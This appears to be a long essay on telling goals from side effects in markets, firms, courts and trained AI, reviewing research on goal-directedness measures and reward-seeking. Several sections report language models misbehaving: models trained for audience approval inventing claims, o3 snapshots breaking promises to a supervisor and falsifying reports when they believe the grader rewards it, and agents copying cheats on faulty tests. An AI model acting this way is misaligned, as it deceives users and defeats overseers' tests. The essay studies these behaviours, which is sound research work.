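A side effect can keep returning after attempts to remove it. Suppose the city bans the dirtiest coal, and bakers switch to the next cheapest kind, which smokes nearly as much. The city bans that too, and the same thing happens again. The smoke returns because bakers keep finding another source of cheap heat, though someone who saw only the smoke might conclude that the market aims at it. So a harm that comes back after a disturbance may be a goal, a means, or a side effect of a means that comes back. One way to tell these apart would be to offer bakers a clean fuel at the same price, which they would have no reason to avoid if smoke were only a side effect.

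Addictive design is harder to classify. An app might earn money from advertisements for every minute people use it. With a plain feed, people use it for 40 minutes a day and are glad of all 40. With an endless feed, they use it for 60 minutes but regret 22 of them, which leaves 38 they are glad of. The company chooses the endless feed because it earns more from 60 minutes than from 40. If advertisers paid only for minutes that users later said were worthwhile, the company would do better with the plain feed. The compulsive use is therefore a means to revenue. The users' tiredness the next morning is a side effect, since it adds no minutes and may reduce use.

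Whether real apps are like this depends on how much of their use people regret and how much of the revenue comes from that use. *The purpose of a system is what it rewards*, by a former Meta employee, reports that the company judged its staff on getting people to spend more time looking at screens and clicking on advertisements. If that is accurate, screen time was a means, and managers recognised it as one. This doesn't show that compulsion was also a means, since people may spend longer on an app because it has improved. Switching from advertising to a flat subscription would test this only roughly, because compulsive users may also be more likely to renew.

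### Whether feeds change what people want

For a recommender to change people's opinions as a means to clicks, its posts must affect opinions, and the changed opinions must produce more clicks. Everitt and colleagues assume both in their example. Field experiments have mostly tested the first. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users of X during the 2024 American election campaign. After ten days of seeing either more or less hostile political content, users' feelings toward the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

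In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months around the 2020 election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. The ranking therefore held users' attention, apparently without relying on changes in their politics over that period.

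Together these experiments suggest that a feed can change attitudes somewhat, at least when researchers reorder it based on hostile content. The change is a means only if people with changed attitudes become more profitable to the platform, and neither experiment tested that. A feed might also change other preferences, such as what people like to watch or how long they can tolerate boredom, which seem more closely tied to clicks than political attitudes are.

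### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win an audience also makes them less honest. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Both were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

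For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose a message. In *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou trained the writing model on the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of the two messages. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing.

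El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals. The audience chose between the models' messages, and GPT-4o checked each message for specific harms. In the results for text feedback below, a win rate of 50 percent is a tie.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Harm measured | Messages with the harm, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
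| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts also became more common in both models. The paper's abstract is confusing about sales and elections, because it pairs a gain from one training run with a harm from another. For example, it lists a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The run with the 6.3-point gain in sales had a 5.7 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and the run with the 14 percent rise had a 5.9-point gain.

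Some of the relative increases also sound larger than they are. The 14 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. The nearly threefold rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much larger, at about 32 more posts. "Disinformation" here means any number or statistic that isn't in the source, so it includes a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

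In the one case El and Zou checked with human readers, people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). This suggests that the gains in persuasiveness were real, but not that people were responding to the false claims in particular.

Deception could have been a means in this experiment. The audience members saw only the messages, so they couldn't check claims against the source. In one case, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. A shopper might well have chosen the case for that reason. If so, the false claim helped the message win, and training would have reinforced the claim because it helped.

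Deception may equally have been a side effect. Audiences might prefer vivid, specific writing, and a model that writes more specifically will sometimes make up the specifics. In that case there would be selection for vividness but only selection of falsehood, as with the small green balls. Or the extra training might have made the models less likely to follow the instruction to stay faithful, whichever messages El and Zou had trained them on. Comparing them with models trained on randomly chosen messages would have helped to check this.

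El and Zou point out that harm and success rose together in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only a few versions of one model, and a side effect could produce the same correlation. Some of the exceptions are more informative. Llama attracted more likes on social media while its disinformation fell, so it did not need to invent more numbers to win there. Success also rose as disinformation fell in some runs where El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by personality. In elections, for example, Qwen with rejection fine-tuning won 54 percent of contests against the original model while its disinformation fell by 12 percent. On average across the four election runs with this audience, disinformation did not rise, although populist language and misrepresentation in sales still did.

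No run removed the link between deception and winning, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. An editor could remove it by correcting every unsupported claim before the audience sees the message, while changing the style as little as possible. The audience would vote on the corrected versions, but the model would train on its own uncorrected ones. If it became less deceptive than a model trained in the usual way, the false claims had been helping it win. If it became just as deceptive, they were probably a side effect, or a means that made too little difference to matter. Asking the audience to choose between each message and its corrected version would help separate the last two possibilities.

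## Deciding which system has the goal

Even if the language models in El and Zou's experiment misstated facts in order to win over an audience, it is unclear whose goal winning was. El and Zou wanted messages the audience would prefer, and their training procedure favoured such messages. The trained models may have contained something that aimed at approval, or they may just have written in a style that earlier approval had made more likely.

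Whether the model or its training procedure has the goal affects what the model will do later. A model that aims at approval may look for new ways to get it in a new setting, even after training stops. If only the training procedure steers toward approval, the model will keep its old behavior but won't acquire new behavior until someone trains it again.

An observer can often find out which system has the goal by replacing one part and leaving the rest alone. If bread prices in a town stay high after every baker has sold up to someone new, the original bakers' aims were not keeping them high. If prices fall as soon as the bakers' association gets a new chairman, the old chairman's aims probably mattered.

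### The state that holds the target

On the strictest view of goals, a system has one only if it contains a state that both represents an outcome and guides what the system does. For example, a bakery might have a staff room poster that reads "Only 5% waste!" and a spreadsheet that cuts tomorrow's flour order whenever more than 5 percent of today's bread is left over. Both represent a level of waste, but only the spreadsheet guides what the bakery does. Raising the spreadsheet's threshold to 20 percent would soon lead the bakery to throw away more bread, while changing the poster to 20 percent would have no effect.

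The target has to stand for an outcome even when the outcome is absent. The spreadsheet's figure still means 5 percent on a day when 12 percent of the bread is left. On this view, the prospector who digs in a hill without gold still has a goal, since the prospector can represent gold that isn't there. The requirement also excludes the marble in the bowl, because nothing in the marble stands for the bottom.

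The main difficulty is finding the representation. A thermostat has a dial, but in a trained neural network the equivalent may be spread across billions of numbers. People can also disagree about how much a state has to do to count as a goal. The spreadsheet can change only the flour order, while an owner who wants less waste can also bake smaller batches, sell yesterday's loaves at half price or give them to a shelter. It seems reasonable to credit the spreadsheet with a very simple goal and the owner with a richer one, because the owner's representation guides many more kinds of action.

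Some AI researchers use a version of this standard. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study whether a model tries to please its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader or another part of the reward process and acts on its beliefs about that process, so a model that scores well out of habit doesn't qualify.

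### Three judges and a retrial

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit apply a similar standard to organizations in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They define an agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states specifying how things should be, and can act on the world when the two don't match. Their example is a robot that scans a table and sets upright any cylinder that has fallen over. A group is an agent if it meets these conditions as a whole and its judgments are consistent enough to act on. A group's judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's judgments are consistent.

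In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit illustrates the problem with a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether to grant a defendant a retrial. The law requires one if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
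| Did the trial use inadmissible evidence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did someone force the confession? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Should there be a retrial? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings. Two of the three reject the first ground for a retrial and two reject the second, but two still want a retrial. If the court votes only on the conclusion, it grants a retrial even though a majority rejects each ground. If it votes on each ground and then applies the law to the results, it refuses a retrial that most of the judges support.

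In 2002, List and Pettit proved that when questions are logically connected like these, no procedure for combining members' opinions can meet all of the following demands. It must work whatever consistent opinions the members hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question. It must also always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up one of the other demands. The court that votes on the grounds gives up using the same rule for every question, because it votes on the two grounds and then works out its answer on the retrial from the results.

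List and Pettit take this as evidence that some groups are agents in their own right. The same three judges, with the same opinions, form a court that grants the retrial under one procedure and refuses it under the other. Someone who knew only what each judge thought about the retrial couldn't predict the court's decision.

The problem also arises over time. Suppose the court finds in March that the evidence was admissible and in June that the confession was voluntary, but in July the majority's view on a retrial conflicts with those findings. The judges can follow either the majority or the court's record. If they regularly follow the record, it guides the court in a way that no judge's opinion of retrials does.

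### Why some firms qualify

A firm can meet List and Pettit's conditions through routine operations. Suppose the founder of a chain of 100 bakeries, now long dead, set a waste target of 5 percent. Every night, head office compares each shop's leftover bread with the target and adjusts the next day's flour delivery. No current employee cares about the figure, and several managers would like fuller shelves. Waste still returns to 5 percent if the chain replaces all its managers, but it rises to 8 percent if someone changes the target to 8. The chain meets the conditions because it has a record of how things are, a specification of how they should be, and a way to act on the difference.

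A group of 100 independent bakeries might also waste about 5 percent of their bread, because at that level the cost of an unsold loaf balances the cost of turning customers away. The average may recover from disturbances just as well, but no stored number sets it. Raising it to 8 percent would require changing the conditions the bakers face, for example by making flour cheaper.

This is the main reason markets don't seem to be group agents. A high price of flour indicates that flour is scarce, which could be called something like a belief, but it doesn't specify how scarce flour ought to be. The market also has no procedure for noticing that its "judgments" conflict and revising them. The buyers and sellers each have goals, and a process like the one Andrew Critch calls robust and agent-agnostic can emerge from their dealings. On the representation view, that isn't enough for the market to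 have a goal as well.

Some markets contain a group agent. If the bakers' association sets a price, checks what each bakery charges and punishes those that charge less, it meets the conditions, even if its members cheat so much that the price falls. Some firms probably don't qualify. A firm whose three partners reverse one another's decisions every week has a name and a bank account, but no stable target guides what it does.

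### What the critics reply

One criticism is that the voting example assumes sincere votes. Judge A wants a retrial and can see that sincere votes on the grounds would prevent it, so A has a reason to vote that the confession was forced, even though A doesn't believe it. A and B then form a majority for that ground, and the court grants the retrial with a consistent set of judgments. To understand why, we have to look at what A wanted and how A used the procedure, which treating the court as an agent would hide.

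The objection is strongest when members care more about the result than about the record and can guess how their colleagues will vote. A judge who has to publish reasons, or who will face the same question next month, may find it harder to vote against their own findings. But the objection shows that a surprising majority isn't enough to establish a group agent, because facts about the individual members may explain it.

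Other critics accept the arithmetic but draw the opposite conclusion. If a group's intention is whatever a fixed rule, such as majority voting, produces from its members' attitudes, then the court really does believe there are no grounds for a retrial and want one anyway. On this reading, the example shows that groups act, but not that they are rational in the way individual agents are.

The bakery chain is better evidence than the court because it doesn't depend on votes, and its target outlasts everyone who chose it, so the strategic-voting objection has little force. A critic could still say that the target works only because employees follow instructions to keep their jobs. That is true, but a person's goals similarly depend on what their brain cells do. To predict the chain's behaviour, we need to know whether it still follows the stored target when the staff change. In firms where it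 does, a regulator who replaces the chief executive but leaves the targets and bonus formulas alone may change little.

### What training selects

Trained AI systems raise a different version of the problem, because a separate training process shapes the system. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. It calls the training process a *base optimizer* and counts the trained model as an optimizer only if the model searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally.

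A system that someone has optimized therefore need not optimize anything itself. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap. People have refined its shape to keep water in, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. A trained model could likewise be a huge collection of rules that worked in the past. This definition is stricter than the representation view, since a thermostat represents a temperature without searching for anything.

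If the model does have an objective, it may differ from the one used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues compared this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who want other things and invented contraception. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a simpler case in 2022. As Højmark and colleagues recount, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

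In that example, the researchers wanted an agent that collects coins, the scoring rule rewarded collecting coins, and the agent ran right. While the coin stayed at the right-hand end, an observer who watched only the agent couldn't have told whether it was seeking the coin or moving right regardless, but moving the coin distinguishes the two. That test still doesn't establish that the agent had the goal of reaching the right-hand end, since it may have had only a habit of moving right. One could test for the goal by blocking the agent's usual path and seeing whether it finds another way there.

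The training process is a better candidate for having a goal than natural selection is. A training program contains a scoring rule and changes the model according to the scores, whereas the moth population contains no such rule. If someone scrambles some of the weights halfway through, further training will often restore the score. If someone changes the rule, further training moves the model toward high scores under the new rule. Training is therefore directed at high scores, roughly as a thermostat is directed at a temperature, but it is not necessarily directed at every trait it produces.

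### A trait that comes along for the ride

Suppose a model writes programs, and the grader checks only whether they work. At first, half of its programs work. Explanatory comments appear in 60 percent of the working programs and 20 percent of the failing ones, perhaps because comments and correct code are both common in the same kind of training text. One step of training makes each working program 1.2 times as likely as before and each failing program 0.8 times as likely.

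| Program | Share before | Change in likelihood | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, has comments | 30% | × 1.2 | 36% |
| Works, no comments | 20% | × 1.2 | 24% |
| Fails, has comments | 10% | × 0.8 | 8% |
| Fails, no comments | 40% | × 0.8 | 32% |

The share of programs with comments rises from 40 to 44 percent, although comments never affect a score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks changes of this kind with the *Price equation*, which the geneticist George Price devised to describe evolution. When the trait of each output is fixed, the equation reduces to

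change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *s*)

Here *s* is the trait score, which is 1 for a program with comments and 0 for one without. The selection weight *w* is the output's new probability divided by its old one. Cov is the covariance, which is the average of *w* × *s* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *s*. In the example, the average of *w* × *s* is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. The average of *w* is 1 and the average of *s* is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.44 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

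To illustrate the equation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulates a simple model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Rewards depend on each action's hidden quality, and some arbitrary traits correlate with that quality. The rewards stay the same across the simulations. Traits that correlate positively with reward become more common, and those that correlate negatively become rarer.

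In Sober's terms, this is selection *of* comments but selection *for* working code. The equation gives the size of the change but doesn't show whether a trait causes high scores or only accompanies them, because the covariance is positive in both cases. Training for longer can help distinguish the two. If training continues until every program works, and working programs keep the same commenting style, comments level off at 60 percent. A trait that itself raised the score would keep spreading among the working programs.

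It therefore matters whether a tendency to reason about the grader earns reward or merely accompanies behavior that does. If it earns reward, training would be selecting a *cognitive pattern*. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a definition of the term as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Such patterns can gain or lose influence through selection. One might be "if there is a test file, find out what it checks", which training can strengthen even though no line of the training program mentions it.

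### When seeking reward pays

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to show when training would favour a pattern of reasoning about reward. Each attempt at a task uses either such reasoning or a local skill, such as a trick for one kind of puzzle. Both routes can eventually reach a perfect score. When an attempt succeeds, its route becomes more likely to be used again, and each route improves with use.

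With only one kind of task, reasoning about reward can win because it works better from the start or because it improves fast enough to soon overtake the local trick. With many kinds of task, it also matters how well practice on one carries over to another. Suppose a training run allows 1,000 attempts. A local trick can get up to 1,000 attempts' worth of practice if there is one kind of task, but only about ten if there are 100 kinds. Reasoning about reward can benefit from all 1,000 attempts in both cases, provided it carries over fully.

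In simulations of the model, reasoning about reward could start out rarer than local skills and still dominate by the end if the tasks were varied enough. This result assumes that such reasoning gave an advantage on average and carried over to other tasks at least as well as the local skills did. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argued in 2019 that varied environments favour models that search for solutions over models that store many separate rules.

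The toy model makes strong assumptions, such as that practicing a local trick never helps with reasoning about reward. Knowing how to program, though, presumably helps an AI model satisfy a grader that checks programs. One commenter objected that the toy model leaves out the difficulty of learning a skill. If reasoning about reward requires the local skill, then reasoning about reward may not be worth learning. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, so being widely useful doesn't make a pattern reward-seeking.

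Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four AI organizations, sets out a more formal approach called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait instead of arguing about it in general terms. Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying the framework in experiments across training pipelines and models.

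These are theories of the training process, which steers toward high scores. Training could produce a reward-seeking model, which would have a goal of its own that remained after training stopped. But the theories can't establish that this has happened, because several kinds of model would do equally well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would lead a model to score as high as possible, and says it is far from certain that training will produce any of them.

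### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model has such a goal, Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader rewards. None of the documents showed an AI acting on this information, and the fine-tuning did not reward doing so. So if the model changed its behaviour, it had to infer the change from the descriptions of the grader.

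A simple version of this test would be ambiguous. If the documents state that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the model starts using them, it may be seeking the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. Højmark and colleagues therefore made one copy of the model believe that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and made another copy believe the reverse. A model that serves users should follow the users' preference in both cases.

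Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks. They attribute this more to that version's training than to the method, since the original model already favoured the grader.

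They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three points of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader against every other authority. Their choices between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

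In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without it. One copy believed that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other believed the reverse.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
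|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so for their main results Højmark and colleagues compare *log-odds*, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), where *R* is the rate of the behaviour. On this scale the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2, which means that changing the belief doubled the odds of breaking the promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

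On this evidence the goal belongs to the model, at least on tasks like these. The late snapshot's behaviour followed its belief about the grader, much as the bakery's waste followed the figure in the spreadsheet. Training best explains how the model came to have that goal. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later snapshots simply learning the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results. Their test doesn't show whether the model values reward for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim. It also can't be taken to describe the o3 that the public used, since these snapshots had no safety training.

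Not all reinforcement learning seems to have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. The amount or variety of training might explain the difference. Training two other open models specifically to cheat on tests did have an effect. In tests of one coding habit, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

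### Cheating that spreads through a team

So far the candidates have been the model and its training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied many agents working together, all built on already trained models. The models' weights didn't change during the experiments, so training can't explain why the same model behaved differently in different settings.

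Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

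A third of team agents had cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it.

Rejecting a cheat helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which could both be right. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the file may supply a method that works. Agents working alone seemed to respond more to the rule about acceptance than to the method. Showing them a working cheat raised the number who cheated only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and crediting the cheat to a teammate whose work had passed made no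 further difference.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent.

The evidence that such a network has cheating as a goal is weak. No part of the network represents how much cheating there is or should be. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the network doesn't tend toward cheating whatever the task. The spread looks more like that of an infection, which can reach a whole town without illness being the town's goal. The network does help explain the outcome, because most of these agents would have behaved well alone.

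The automated check comes closest to having a shared target, since it accepts whatever passes the visible tests. The agents' aims are harder to identify. Many wrote that they copied earlier work because it had been accepted, which suggests that they were trying to get their own work accepted, but such explanations can leave out what caused the behaviour. Cheating was not inevitable. When Vaid used Claude Opus 5.5 instead, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even though it could see an accepted cheat.

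Replacing the model or changing what the agents see can therefore stop the cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. A developer who tested each agent alone would have had little reason to make either change.

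## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Few systems pursue a goal every time. Even the late snapshot of o3 sometimes kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and a profit-seeking firm sometimes chooses the less profitable of two plans. Goal-directedness therefore seems to come in degrees, and several researchers have tried to quantify it. Most start from an idea of Daniel Dennett's.

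### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the *design stance*, we rely on how it was meant to work, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. In the *intentional stance*, we predict what the thing will do by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" (Dennett, quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). On this view, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

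Orseau and colleagues give three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a network within AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

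### A goal for everything

Goal-directedness is hard to measure because we can invent a goal to fit any behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

The mathematical version of this *triviality objection* uses a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a score. Whatever a system did, it maximized the utility function that gives 1 to exactly what it did and 0 to everything else. It also maximized the function that gives 0 to everything, because every action then scores the same.

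Neither function helps predict anything, because we have to watch the system to write the first, and the second fits all behaviour equally. A useful measure therefore has to limit which goals count, or require a goal to do more than fit past behaviour. The measures below differ mainly in how they do this.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's criterion into a calculation. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves one square.

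The observer first draws a causal model. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer then picks out the decision (the move) and a candidate goal, here a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The third step is to work out how a mouse with that goal would behave. Counting only perfect mice would be unfair, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest *entropy*, or unpredictability, among all policies that do equally well. Under this policy, a mouse that gets the cheese 80 percent of the time has an 80 percent chance of heading for it, whichever side it is on. Using this policy avoids assuming, for instance, that the mouse is perfect on the left and clumsy on the right.

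Finally, the observer finds the competence level whose policy best predicts the real mouse, and compares its predictions with chance. For a single decision, the formula is

MEG = max over *m* of E[ln *m*(*D*) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *D* is the option the system actually takes, *n* is the number of options, and *m*(*D*) is the probability that a least committal policy *m* gives to that option in the situation the system faces. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. If there are several decisions, the formula adds up their terms.

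If a mouse heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time, the policy that best predicts it also heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time. The average logarithm of that policy's predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

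These scores are in *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The perfect mouse's score of 0.69 nats equals one bit. Raising *e* to the score shows how much better the goal predicts than chance. For the perfect mouse the factor is 2, because the goal gives every move a probability of 1 instead of ½. For the 80 percent mouse it is about 1.2.

The measure sensibly stays the same when every utility is doubled, and gives zero for random behaviour and for any goal that the system can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the triviality objection by letting the observer choose variables that exclude the system's own actions. Without that restriction, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the maximum score for "doing what it does". For the same reason, they think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward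 the text it writes.

### A firm with two possible goals

Suppose a bakery repeatedly chooses between two plans and takes the more profitable one 70 percent of the time. If the difference in profit is always the same size, its score for profit is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.69, or about 0.08. One decision is therefore weak evidence. After ten such decisions, someone who picks the more profitable plan 70 percent of the time would be about twice as likely to produce the bakery's record as someone choosing by coin toss. After 100, they would be about 3,700 times as likely.

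The bakery might be pursuing market share instead. Suppose that in 60 of 100 decisions the same plan is better for both profit and market share, and in the other 40 the goals conflict.

| Decisions | Number | Bakery takes the more profitable plan | Bakery takes the plan that gains more market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals agree | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Goals conflict | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 78 |
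| Score per decision | | 0.08 | 0.17 |

As a candidate goal, market share scores twice as high as profit on the same choices, again assuming equal stakes each time. The bakery looked fairly interested in profit mainly because the profitable plan was so often the one that gained customers. A mixture of the two goals, with market share weighted about one and a half times as heavily as profit, scores higher still, at 0.23, partly because it has an extra number to adjust. Adding candidate goals can never lower the best score, so an observer who keeps adding them should test the best-scoring one on new decisions.

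If the goals had agreed in all 100 decisions, their scores would have tied at 0.08. The scores would also have tied if the goals had always conflicted, because a system that reliably misses a target scores as high as one that reliably hits it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a signed version, in which doing worse than chance gives a negative score. The signed version seems clearly better for harmful outcomes, since a firm that reliably avoids an accident shouldn't score as if it were seeking one.

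The score also depends on the size of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues measured the best possible policies for goals of different sizes in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. The score was 37.8 when one square counted as the goal, 21.4 for two squares and 16.8 for three, though it rose slightly to 18.9 for four. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of effort because many policies reach it by accident. Scores also rise with the number of decisions and options, so comparing a bakery's score directly with an airline's makes little sense.

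A high score doesn't show whether an outcome is a system's goal or only a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision is linked to an outcome only through some intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for that step as for the outcome, provided that the observer considers every possible utility function for each. If a bakery's choices affect profit only through the number of loaves it sells, it will score at least as high for selling loaves as for making a profit. Finding out which one is the goal still requires breaking the link between sales and profit.

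### A goal against a mechanical rule

Doing better than chance is weak evidence that a system is goal-directed. A bakery that always picks the cheaper supplier might choose the more profitable plan 70 percent of the time without anyone working out the profit. Orseau and colleagues use a stricter test, which asks whether a system is more likely to be an *agent*, described by a goal, or a *device*, described by a rule for reacting to inputs. They start with even odds and update them with Bayes' rule as they observe the system's actions.

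One experiment compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons but makes occasional mistakes. As a device, it reacts only to what is in front of it and to its last move. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because simple reactions were unlikely to lead it to a place so hard to reach. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, it was almost certainly a device. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicts the wall-follower's path better than the goal of avoiding walls does.

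This approach limits trivial goals by giving each goal a prior probability, which can be lower for complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues warn that one way of setting these penalties might make everything look like an agent, and suggest doubling the penalty on goals to compensate. The answer therefore depends on the observer's assumptions, as they acknowledge in their subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*. That seems acceptable because the approach includes the comparison that matters most for firms, which often follow habits that happen to be profitable.

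### Changing what actions lead to

Both of these measures judge a system by what it did, but a system can do the right thing by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. No plug could do better, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The paper therefore counts as agents those systems that would choose differently if their choices had different effects.

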